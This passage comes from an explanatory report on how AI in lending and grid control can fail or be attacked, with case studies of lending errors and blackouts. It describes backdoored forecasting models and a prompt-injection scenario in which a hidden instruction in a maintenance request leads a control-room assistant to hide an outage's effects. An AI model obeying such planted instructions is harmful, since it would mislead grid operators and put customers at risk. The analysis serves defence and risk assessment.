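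Kortmann and Cramer also found that the size of the change mattered less than its direction. Suppose the true prices are €40 at noon and €80 in the evening. A false forecast of €60 and €100 is wrong by €20 in both hours, but the factory still runs at noon. A forecast of €65 and €55 is wrong by €25 in both, and the factory runs in the evening instead and pays double. A utility that judges a forecasting model only by its average error could therefore miss the model's most costly weakness.

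Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasting in which training models on examples of manipulated data made them harder to manipulate but less accurate on unaltered data. A utility using such models would get less accurate forecasts every day, even if nobody ever attacked it.

### Poisoned models and compromised suppliers

Data poisoning can leave a hidden weakness, called a backdoor, in a forecasting model. The model forecasts normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its recent data, and then produces the forecast the attacker chose. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built such attacks on forecasts of solar power and other distributed energy resources in *Mind the Intention*, and tested them on four standard local networks with 13 to 123 buses.

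When the trigger was present, network schedules made with the poisoned model cost on average 18.5% more than the best possible schedule, compared with 1.3% more with an unpoisoned model. In one test, the forecast overstated solar power, so the batteries didn't charge enough beforehand. The network then had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt electric car charging. If the operator couldn't limit car charging, the scheduling software found no workable plan.

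This kind of poisoning is hard to find. A bank can test a new lending model on older, well-checked loans, but a similar test is unlikely to reveal a backdoored forecasting model, which performs almost normally on clean records. Two anomaly detectors that Chen, Xie and colleagues tried on the poisoned data did little better than guessing. The detectors did better against some older backdoor methods, which could also leave obvious errors such as solar output at night. However, the attacker has to corrupt the training data and later place the trigger in the live data.

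Averaging several models, as ERCOT does, would dilute the effect of a backdoor in one of them. If one of seven forecasts is 700 megawatts too low and the other six are right, a plain average is 100 megawatts too low. Averaging doesn't help if all seven models were trained on the same poisoned records.

A supplier could bring a poisoned model into many utilities at once. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) describes how utilities build AI themselves, buy products that contain it, or install devices with AI inside, such as smart meters. Smaller utilities often buy AI products, and many lack the bargaining power to make a vendor change them. They may not be able to inspect the training data or find out who can alter the next update. A vendor may also go out of business and leave the utility with a model that nobody maintains.

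Some companies ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in a product. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that these lists are still immature in practice. Even a complete list of programs might not reveal a backdoor in an AI model, because the backdoor is in the numbers the model has learned.

### Controllers that act on what they measure

A false reading can do harm faster when software acts on it without waiting for a person. For example, an emergency controller can be trained by reinforcement learning to disconnect customers when the voltage stays too low. If an attacker makes a healthy voltage look low, the controller may cut off customers unnecessarily. If the false reading then stays low, the controller may cut off more, as it would if the first cut had been too small. An attacker could also make a low voltage look normal, which could stop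 the controller from acting when it should.

False measurements can also deceive an ordinary relay, but its settings are fixed and known. A neural network may respond to combinations of readings that nobody has tested, and an attacker with a copy of it can search for those combinations in a simulator. The opponent in RTE's harder competition disconnected lines, so the competition tested how well agents coped with damage but not with false data.

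There is less evidence about attacks on autonomous grid control than about attacks on detectors and forecasts. Zografopoulos and colleagues list unsafe or destabilising actions as the likely result, but don't give success rates. The danger to large grids is also mostly in the future, since emergency controllers of this kind are still at the research stage.

The danger is more immediate for batteries and car chargers, which software already controls. An attacker could manipulate that software through the prices it responds to. Kortmann and Cramer's earlier research found that manipulated price forecasts could cause significant losses in industrial demand response, even if the attacker didn't know the forecasting model. The research also covered batteries that trade electricity. The larger worry for the grid as a whole is that many devices might react at once. A false low price could start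 thousands of home chargers at the same time, even if the attacker hadn't broken into any of them.

### Instructions in control-room documents

Language-model assistants in control rooms are vulnerable to prompt injection, as they are at lenders. For example, a company's request to take a line out of service could include a hidden instruction to report that the outage affects no other line. An assistant that sorts requests might then fail to flag this one, and a busy reviewer could approve the outage for the same day as work on the only other line that supplies a city.

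Fewer people can send documents to a control room than can apply for a loan, and the operator usually knows who they are. But many companies send maintenance requests, and an intruder with access to one company's e-mail could write to the operator in that company's name. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that prompt injection could lead an assistant to give operators unsafe or misleading advice, but they don't report testing this on a working control-room assistant.

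PNNL proposes checking an assistant's advice with a power-flow program. This offers some protection because a hidden instruction can't change the physical laws the program uses. The assistant could still undermine the check by choosing the wrong case or leaving the result out of its summary. The check is safer if the program runs automatically on every request and sends its warnings straight to the reviewer.

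### Why not open the breakers?

The classic attack on state estimation, which requires both knowledge of the grid and control of well-placed meters, may be needlessly elaborate. An intruder who can falsify dozens of readings inside a utility's network may also be able to open circuit breakers, as intruders did in Ukraine in 2015, and cut off customers at once. False data does harm only if a person or a program acts on it before anyone notices.

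Manipulating the AI can require less access than sending commands to the grid directly. Someone who alters an outside weather feed doesn't have to enter the utility's network, and someone who writes a maintenance request already has a legitimate way to send it. Even inside the network, an attacker who can change readings can't always send commands.

False data can also make a direct attack worse by hiding it. Suppose an intruder disconnects line 1–3 in the triangle. All 320 megawatts for the two groups of customers then have to flow through line 1–2, and 280 of them continue along line 2–3. If those lines can carry only 250 megawatts each, the operator has to reduce demand quickly or risk losing them too. False readings that show line 1–3 still in service could delay that response.

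The simulations by Ren and colleagues support this concern, since false data often hid lines that the attacker had tampered with and raised false alarms about others. But the simulated attacker had already damaged the grid and blocked its measurements, so the results show how deception could add to a break-in but provide little evidence on whether it could replace one. Utilities need separate precautions against deception and break-ins, because restricting access to the breaker controls would not prevent an outside weather service from supplying a false temperature.

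## What harm follows when a lending system is wrong or attacked?

A lender eventually finds the losses from wrongly approved loans in its accounts. But when a lending system wrongly refuses people or overcharges them, the error can last for years, because applicants rarely know what the software calculated and the lender has little reason to check for it.

Three US cases show how such errors happen and how long they take to correct. All three began with the companies' own mistakes or choices rather than with attacks, and most of the software was simpler than modern machine learning.

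| Company | What went wrong | Kind of software | How long it lasted | People affected | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Overstated fees in a test for mortgage relief | Fixed formula | At least 2011 to April 2018 | About 3,200 mortgage accounts | About $77.2 million, by a regulator's count |
| Equifax | Wrong date used to calculate credit scores | Ordinary code feeding scoring models | 17 March to 8 April 2022 | About 4 million | $100 million settlement, with preliminary court approval |
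| Earnest | Scoring students partly by their college's default rate (alleged) | Hand-weighted scorecard | Until September 2017 | Not published | $2.5 million, paid to the state |

### Wells Fargo's fee calculation

A homeowner who falls behind on a mortgage can sometimes avoid foreclosure, the forced sale of the home, by getting a loan modification, such as a lower interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, a US Treasury programme paid mortgage companies $1,000 for each permanent modification and required them to follow its rules on who qualified. Wells Fargo used a software tool to apply those rules.

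The tool overstated the attorneys' fees in its calculation. The programme capped these fees, and the borrowers who sued alleged that the bank added the cap to the fees it actually incurred. If a lawyer charged $1,500 and the cap was $2,000, the tool would have used $3,500 instead of $1,500. This account comes from *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

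A few thousand dollars in fees would change the result only for borrowers who barely qualified, so most of the tool's decisions would have looked right. The order describes another error at the bank, in which a loan-decision tool produced wrong escrow figures (money set aside for taxes and insurance) in 76,720 accounts. This led to only about 184 wrongful refusals, or one for every 417 accounts. A reviewer who checked 100 of those accounts at random would probably have found no wrongful refusals.

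Wells Fargo noticed the fee problem in late 2013, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. The bank reviewed the error, concluded that it hadn't affected anyone's chances of a loan modification, and tried to correct the calculation. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction hadn't worked. The bank had kept wrongly refusing modifications for more than four years after it knew something was wrong with the formula.

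The bank took even longer to identify the victims. In November 2018, it said it had wrongly refused 870 borrowers and foreclosed on about 545 of them, up from an earlier estimate of 400 foreclosures, Fortune (2018) reported. A class action for 505 borrowers who had lost their homes won final approval in October 2020. Shortly afterwards, the bank identified another 741 people who belonged in the class. The CFPB later counted about 3,200 accounts with wrong outcomes, including foreclosures.

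One of the borrowers, Alicia Hernandez, owned a condominium in New Jersey and defaulted around 2012 or 2013. Wells Fargo refused her a trial modification and foreclosed in 2015. Three years later, the bank sent her a letter saying it had miscalculated, with a cheque for about $15,000.

The class settlements raised each borrower's total compensation, including the first cheque, to 38% of the unpaid loan, with a reduction for time spent in arrears. Someone who had owed $200,000 and received $15,000 would get a further $61,000 before any reduction. An expert for the first 505 borrowers had estimated their losses at up to $50 million, or about $99,000 each, counting the lost value of the home and the extra cost of renting. They settled for $18.5 million. In the later group, 104 people also claimed for severe emotional distress and received between $11,400 and $34,420 each.

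No machine learning was involved, and a programmer could have seen the mistake by reading the formula. A neural network has no single line where a fee is added twice, so to find a similar flaw, the bank would have to test how the network's decisions change as the fee changes.

### Equifax's frozen date

Credit scores depend on dates because an old missed payment counts for less than a recent one. On 17 March 2022, the credit bureau Equifax put test code on a live server that calculated scores. Some of the inputs then used a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025).

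Suppose a scoring model counts missed payments from the past 24 months, and the server's date is stuck three months in the past. A payment missed 25 months ago would still count against the borrower. One missed last month wouldn't count, so that borrower's score would be too high. Scoring models, including FICO's, could make these errors even while working as designed.

Equifax's coding error lasted about three weeks. By the company's analysis, it lowered the credit scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, and those of 139,000 by at least 25. Equifax told the public in August, almost four months after correcting the code.

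A lower score changes an approval decision only if it falls below the lender's cutoff. If the cutoff is 660, a drop from 670 to 645 leads to a denial, but a drop from 780 to 755 does not. Equifax said at the time that only a small number of people might have received a different decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Equifax May Face Class-Action Suit After Credit-Score Glitch* (2022). A Florida woman who sued the company alleged that the error had forced her into a car loan that cost about $150 more a month. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have been offered worse terms.

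The regulator fined Equifax $15 million in January 2025 for this error and for mishandling people's disputes about their credit files. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action, the largest such settlement under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to lawyers for the class quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). A judge gave preliminary approval on 17 August (Orrick, *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement*, 2026). Equifax still denies liability.

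The class has about 4 million members, so the fund amounts to $25 each before legal and administrative costs. Only people who file a valid claim share the money. If one in ten did, each would receive less than $250, which would cover under two months of the extra car payments alleged in the original suit. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) defines the class as people whose reported score or underlying data differed from what it should have been, including those whose scores were too high. A simple payout is cheaper to run than working out what each person lost, which would require reconstructing millions of lending decisions, but it compensates the worst-hit borrowers poorly.

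### Earnest's scorecard

The allegations against Earnest, a US student lender, concern software that worked as its builders intended, unlike the software that failed at Wells Fargo and Equifax. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). The company denies the allegations and any violation of the law.

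Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen by hand. Until September 2017, one input was the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. A graduate with a steady job and no missed payments could lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this input made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

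The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how such a problem can carry over to a later model. Earnest allegedly designed its later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. Suppose underwriters refused 30% of applicants from one college and 10% from another, although both groups repaid equally well. A model trained to predict these decisions would refuse a larger share of applicants from the first college. It would also look accurate in testing, because the test would compare its predictions with the underwriters' decisions.

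Human judgment also made the results less consistent. Until 2018, Earnest let its underwriters override the model on approval and price without a written policy for exceptions and without routinely recording them. For example, they could give a discount to someone who worked at a top law firm. The state alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results.

Some refused applicants also received the wrong explanation. Staff chose reasons from a menu that sometimes left out educational factors the model used, and when the right reason was missing, they picked another. An applicant refused partly because of their college might therefore have spent months trying to improve something that had made little difference.

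The state's definition of an "AI model" covers any algorithmic tool for automated lending decisions, so the case is weaker evidence about machine learning than headlines about AI lending suggest. The settlement gives no count of the people harmed. The money goes to the state, which may but need not pass some of it to consumers. The settlement came almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the college default rate, and two years after the company stopped automatically refusing applicants who lacked at least a green card.

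### What manipulation could cost a lender

An attacker who gets a model to approve bad loans, for instance with forged payslips, mainly harms the lender. The loss depends on how many loans are affected and how long the lender takes to notice.

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans of $10,000 each. As before, it earns 12% on a repaid loan and loses 60% on a default. Manipulation got 200 of the loans approved, and 80% of those default. Of the other 9,800, 5% default.

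Of the 200 manipulated loans, 160 default and cost $6,000 each, while 40 earn $1,200 each, for a net loss of $912,000. The other loans earn about $8.23 million, so the lender still makes about $7.32 million. Without the manipulation, the 10,000 loans would have made it $8.4 million. Manipulating 2% of the loans costs the lender $1.08 million, or 13% of its profit.

Each honest loan has an expected profit of $840, and each manipulated one an expected loss of $4,560. If *s* is the manipulated share, the total is

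10,000 × (840 − 5,400*s*)

which reaches zero when *s* is about 15.6%.

| Manipulated share | Overall default rate | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | $8.40 million |
| 1% | 5.75% | $7.86 million |
| 2% | 6.5% | $7.32 million |
| 5% | 8.75% | $5.70 million |
| 10% | 12.5% | $3.00 million |
| 20% | 20.0% | −$2.40 million |

A lender with thinner margins can tolerate much less manipulation. At a 6% margin, the honest portfolio would earn $2.7 million, and manipulation of about 5.5% of the loans would erase that profit. The assumed 60% loss is also low for fraud, because someone who never intended to repay may not make a single payment. If the lender lost 95% on each manipulated loan that defaulted, the 200 loans would cost it $1.47 million instead of $912,000.

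The share of manipulated loans will probably grow, because people repeat or sell a method that works. Suppose the lender makes 2,500 loans a quarter, and the manipulated share doubles each quarter, from 2% in the first to 16% in the fourth. Over the year, 750 manipulated loans cut the expected profit from $8.4 million to $4.35 million, and the last quarter's loans lose money overall. If borrowers take a year to default, the lender will have made all 750 loans before it sees the first defaults.

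An ordinary forecasting error can cost more than this. If the model misjudges all borrowers and 20% of them default, the lender loses $2.4 million, the same as if manipulation had affected one loan in five. The attack is easier to stop once the lender finds it, because blocking one source of forged documents may be enough, whereas correcting the forecasting error requires rebuilding the model or tightening the cutoff for everyone.

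### Refusals, prices and unequal errors

A lender that wrongly refuses a borrower with a 10% chance of default gives up an expected profit of $480 on a $10,000 loan. The harm to the borrower depends on what the money was for. Someone who can't repair a car may lose a job, while someone who wanted a new kitchen can wait. Lenders don't bear this harm, so a cutoff that maximises profit doesn't account for it.

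Approved applicants can also lose money. Under the pricing rule used earlier, a model that puts a borrower's chance of default at 14% instead of 10% adds about $310 to the cost of a one-year, $10,000 loan. This error is harder to notice than a refusal because the borrower may never see the price they should have been offered.

False fraud alarms cause another kind of harm. From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo relied largely on an automated system to flag suspicious deposits for employees to review. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts, not just the suspect money. The CFPB found that customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average. More than a million people were affected, and the bank paid over $160 million in compensation. Most of the damage came from how the bank responded to an alarm. It later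 began using smaller holds when those were enough to prevent further fraud.

Models can also make more mistakes about some groups than others. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The 12-month default rate was 15.2%. The models did not use sensitive attributes, but the study tracked how they treated a group marginalised by ethnicity and economic background.

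The basic logistic regression ranked a good borrower above a defaulter 73.4% of the time. Its approval rate for the marginalised group was 0.67 times the rate for other applicants, so if it approved 60% of the others, it approved about 40% of the group. That gap alone doesn't prove the model was wrong, because the groups might have had different default rates.

Alcarva also found that, among applicants who would repay, the approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for members of the marginalised group than for others. For 900 members of that group who would repay, this means about 149 additional wrongful refusals. Removing ethnicity from the data doesn't prevent this, because other inputs, such as address or type of work, can be related to ethnicity.

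A neural network was more accurate, ranking pairs correctly 79.2% of the time, but it widened the approval gap, lowering the ratio to 0.58. A lender that chose its model by accuracy alone would have picked the neural network despite the wider gap.

Alcarva then tested ways to reduce the gap. One, called reweighing, gives some past cases more influence during training and others less. Suppose 20% of past borrowers belong to the group and 85% of all borrowers repaid. If group membership and repayment were unrelated, 17% of borrowers would be group members who repaid. If the real figure is 15%, each of those cases gets a weight of 17/15, or about 1.13. Group members who defaulted make up 5% of borrowers instead of the expected 3%, so each gets a weight of 3/5, or 0.6. In the weighted data, both groups have the same default rate.

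Reweighing raised the approval ratio to 0.85 and lowered the ranking figure by only 1.1 percentage points. Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. It raised the ratio to 0.84 with a ranking figure of 76.5%, still better than the basic logistic regression's.

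These results suggest that a lender can remove much of the inequality with a modest loss of accuracy. They come from one lender, though, and a small drop in ranking accuracy could still matter to a business with thin margins. Reweighing also trains the model to ignore any real difference in default rates between the groups, so the lender may underestimate the risk of some loans. Because a lender sees repayment only from people it lent to, no such study can fully measure errors among applicants it refused.

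Language models raise a different problem because they learn associations from huge amounts of text unrelated to the lender's customers. Bowen, Price and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They varied the stated race and credit score on real mortgage applications, then asked models from three leading companies whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Since the rest of the application stayed the same, any difference between Black and white applicants had to come from the stated race.

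The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. The gap was widest for people with low scores and for risky loans. When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

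That remedy is unusually easy to apply, but it depends on someone including the instruction and on the model still following it after an update. Real applications may also reveal race indirectly, through a name or neighbourhood, and the instruction might work less well in those cases. The models tested are now old, and the euro-area banks in the ECB's workshops did not use generative AI for scoring, so the experiment is better evidence of what could go wrong than of what is happening to mortgage applicants today.

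### When many lenders use the same model

An applicant refused by one lender can normally try another, but this helps less if both lenders use the same model. Researchers call the widespread use of one algorithm an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given creditworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they use the same model and cutoff, the chance is 1 in 10. Even a shared model that wrongly refuses only 5% would shut 50 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants out of all five lenders, while the less accurate independent models would shut out almost nobody.

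Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed a related problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), where employers choose from the same pool of candidates. They proved that employers can make worse choices overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use. An employer with its own method may spot a good candidate whom others missed, but employers with a shared ranking miss the same people. Each employer still has a reason to adopt the algorithm, because doing so would improve its own choices.

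Unlike an employer, which may have only one vacancy, a lender can approve everyone above its cutoff. Lenders that share a model can also choose different cutoffs, so one may reject an applicant with a score of 650 while another approves them. But if the model mistakenly scores an applicant far below all the cutoffs, all of those lenders would still reject them.

Lenders used similar credit-bureau data and scores long before machine learning, so it isn't realistic to compare AI lending with a system in which lenders decide completely independently. The Equifax scoring error reached JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally Financial, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Scoring Mistake by Equifax Leads to Class Action Lawsuit Investigation*, a web page seeking potential plaintiffs. Some lenders that calculated their own scores were also exposed, because Equifax sold them the incorrect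 inputs.

Using several suppliers can limit the effect of such an error. US mortgage lenders have traditionally obtained scores from three national bureaus and used the middle one. If the correct scores were 700, 702 and 705, and one bureau's error turned 702 into 670, the middle score would fall only from 702 to 700. A lender that relied on that bureau alone would have used 670. But if a credit card company sent the same wrong record to all three bureaus, all three scores would be wrong.

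A shared model also lets a fraudster who learns how to deceive one lender's software try the same false application at every lender that uses it, possibly on the same day. If 20 lenders each had the portfolio described above, with 2% of loans manipulated, their combined profits would fall by $21.6 million. But a vendor that serves all 20 may notice a repeated phone number or document that would look harmless to any one of them, and can correct the model for everyone at once.

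### Could lending models cause a financial crisis?

Shared errors could threaten the wider financial system if many banks lost money at the same time. Suppose ten lenders each have a 1-in-20 chance of using a seriously wrong model in a given year. The chance that at least five are wrong in the same year is about 1 in 16,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 20 if all ten use the same model.

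The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that weaknesses shared by widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and so misprice credit and lend to the wrong borrowers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has raised similar concerns about common models and dependence on a small number of AI suppliers. It reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring these risks and lacked good data.

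Both bodies were describing how a crisis could develop, not reporting that lending models had caused one. A shared flaw could cause a crisis only if many lenders relied on the flawed model for much of their lending and their other checks missed the problem. The banks in the ECB's workshops tended to add AI scoring to their existing tools, at least at first, which makes that less likely.

Banks also have to fund part of their lending with capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Suppose the lender in the example has $8 million of capital behind its $100 million of loans. If a fifth of the loans were manipulated, the $2.4 million loss would use up 30% of the capital, but the lender would survive. About 30% of the loans would have to be manipulated to wipe out the capital. If the model was instead wrong about everyone, the default rate would have to reach about 28% to have the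 same effect.

Lenders also have time to limit their losses, because consumer loans go bad over months and a lender can stop approving new ones in a day. Lenders differ in their customers, cutoffs and types of loan, so a model that overestimates self-employed people's incomes would badly hurt a lender that specialises in such customers but hardly affect one that lends mostly to salaried staff.

These protections are weaker outside banking. Non-bank lenders generally don't face the same capital rules, and some sell their loans to investors, who then bear the losses. If investors lose confidence in a model, they may stop buying the loans it approves, and lenders that depend on those sales may have to stop lending, even to good borrowers.

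Capital also doesn't protect applicants if a shared model becomes too cautious. If most lenders used models that responded to bad economic signals by cutting approvals, as Upstart's did in 2025, borrowers could lose access to credit just as their incomes fell, and some who would otherwise have refinanced a debt might default on it. Those defaults would then enter the models' data and appear to justify the cuts.

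## What harm follows when grid control is wrong or attacked?

A power grid can collapse in under a minute, while consumer loans go bad over months. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal blacked out completely 32 seconds after the first of three large losses of generation. A blackout also hurts people who had no dealings with whoever made the mistake, and in extreme weather it can kill them.

Official investigators have not blamed AI control for any of the events in the table. The events are still useful evidence because an AI system could fail in some of the same ways.

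| Event | What failed | Who was affected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | Alarm software, monitoring, tree trimming and coordination | About 50 million people | Up to 4 days in the US; over a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Remote access, which intruders used to open breakers | About 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | A substation's controls, which malware operated | Part of Kyiv | About an hour |
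| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Voltage control and generator protection | Nearly everyone on the mainland of both countries | About 12 hours in Portugal and 15½ in Spain |
| Poland, December 2025 | Weak logins at wind farms, solar farms and heat plants | No customers lost heat or power | A short stoppage at one plant |

### From an overload to a blackout

Suppose three identical lines carry 900 megawatts into a city, 300 each, and each can safely carry 400. If a fault disconnects one line, the other two have to carry 450 megawatts each. They heat up and sag. If one touches a tree, a relay disconnects it, and the last line has to carry all 900 megawatts. Another relay soon disconnects that line, and the city loses power. Operators could have stopped this cascading failure by cutting the city's demand by 100 megawatts after the first fault.

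Operators normally limit flows so that the grid can survive the loss of any single line, which here means a total of 800 megawatts. If a forecast is 100 megawatts too low, or false data injection hides the extra flow, the total can exceed 800 megawatts while each line is still well within its own limit. Nothing happens until a fault occurs that the grid should have survived. Investigators might then trace the blackout to a tree, even though a bad forecast had removed the safety margin.

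A cascade can also disconnect power stations, or split the grid into parts that don't have enough generation. The frequency then falls, and it falls faster when the spinning generators hold less energy. Engineers express this energy as an inertia constant, *H*, the number of seconds for which it could supply the whole grid.

Take a 50 Hz grid that carries 30 gigawatts and has an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Its generators hold 120 gigajoules. If it suddenly loses 3 gigawatts of generation, the frequency at first falls by

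50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.625 Hz per second

The formula contains a 2 because a spinning object's energy depends on the square of its speed, so slowing by 1% releases about 2% of that energy. If nothing corrected the drop, the frequency would fall from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds, and at 49 Hz relays in continental Europe start to disconnect customers. In practice, generator governors and fast reserves respond and slow the fall.

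With half the inertia, the same drop would take 0.8 seconds. Solar panels and batteries have no spinning mass, so a grid that relies on them can have less inertia. Batteries can make up for some of the lost inertia by responding very quickly.

The same formula shows how large an AI error must be to threaten a whole grid. If a software mistake started 100,000 car chargers at once, the extra 700 megawatts would lower this grid's frequency by about 0.15 Hz per second. Matching the loss of 3 gigawatts would take almost 430,000 chargers.

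### Silent alarms in 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected parts of eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, where the control room's alarms failed and nobody there noticed for over an hour.

A separate safeguard had already failed. MISO, the organisation that oversaw reliability in the region, used a state estimation program to check for dangerous overloads. Soon after noon, bad input data made the program's results useless. An analyst fixed the data but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on.

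FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41, the server running it failed and automatically passed its programs, including the stalled alarm software, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both servers paged the company's IT staff, who didn't tell the control room. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen and they hadn't checked with the operators.

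The rest of the system kept collecting valid data, though at times the operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Operators could have searched those screens for trouble, but they didn't know they needed to. When a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it. Its operators discounted such warnings because they were relying on an outdated picture of the grid.

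FirstEnergy's first major line failed at 15:05:41 when it touched a tree, according to BTW Media. More lines failed over the next hour. At 16:05:57, another important line failed and started a cascade that no operator could have stopped by hand. By 16:12, the north-eastern grid had broken into several pieces.

Before the 2003 blackout, operators had about an hour in which cutting some demand in Ohio might have prevented the wider outage. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, including their failure to keep trees away from lines, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation.

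None of the failed software was AI, but an AI tool that sorts alarms could do similar harm by omitting an important alarm. An operator who sees no warnings can't easily tell whether the grid is healthy or the software has failed. The 2003 blackout shows how much harm a missing alarm can do, but not how often an AI tool would omit one.

### Too much voltage in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with high voltage rather than overloaded lines. It was the first known blackout of this kind, and it stranded train passengers across Spain and Portugal, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

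Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and a surplus raises the voltage. Operators can absorb the surplus with some generators or devices called shunt reactors.

The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, explains how Spain ran short of ways to absorb reactive power. That morning, power and voltage on the grid began to swing. Operators damped the swings, but their measures also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage. When the voltage was low, they had disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and they could only reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to switch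 in the rest.

Many wind and solar plants made the problem worse because their settings kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output. Suppose a solar farm absorbs 10 units of reactive power for every 100 megawatts it produces. If its output falls from 300 megawatts to 100, the reactive power it absorbs falls from 30 units to 10, even if the voltage is already too high. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than Spain's rules required.

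Generators then began to disconnect to protect themselves from the high voltage, some sooner than the rules allowed. Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation at 12:32:57, another 727 at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. Each disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage further. By 12:33:21, the grid had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. When the frequency fell, relays automatically disconnected customers, as designed. This couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because disconnecting customers lightens the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

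The blackout was complete at 12:33:29, according to Digital Substation. Power Peak Digest reported that some early attempts to restart power stations failed, and that engineers fully restored the Portuguese transmission grid at 00:22 the next day and the Spanish grid at 04:00.

ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, and AI is not among them. One factor was that people switched the reactors too slowly, which is an argument for more automation. That automation wouldn't require AI, because a device with fixed settings can switch a reactor when the voltage passes a threshold.

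The blackout also illustrates a risk of training AI in simulators. A controller that had learned to handle low voltage by disconnecting customers might have done the same here and made things worse, unless its designers had simulated a kind of blackout that had never happened. Conventional checks might also have missed the danger. Digital Substation reports that operators' calculations that morning had shown the grid could survive the loss of any single component. PNNL proposes using the same test to check an AI assistant's advice.

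### Attacks on Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies within half an hour of each other. They operated the breakers themselves rather than leaving it to software. The companies believed the intruders had stolen genuine login details beforehand. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US government's account, is based on interviews with staff, and its investigators could not independently review the technical evidence.

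The intruders also tried to slow the recovery by erasing files, corrupting devices that connected substations to the control rooms, and scheduling the backup power for some servers to switch off. Even so, the outages lasted only one to six hours, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026). eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber-Attack* reports that 27 substations were affected. After restoring power, the companies still had to run their networks with limited controls.

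A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017), a US industry analysis, examines the malware that attackers reportedly used. The malware could use the substation's own communication protocols to send commands to breakers, so nobody had to operate each one by hand. It followed prewritten instructions and did not use AI, so attackers had automated tools for causing a blackout years before language models could write code.

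The Polish attack of 29 December 2025 reached more sites but cut off no customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms. The attackers got in through remote-access devices that didn't require a second proof of identity, then used default passwords to damage the farms' controllers. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. The attackers also tried to erase data at a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked them.

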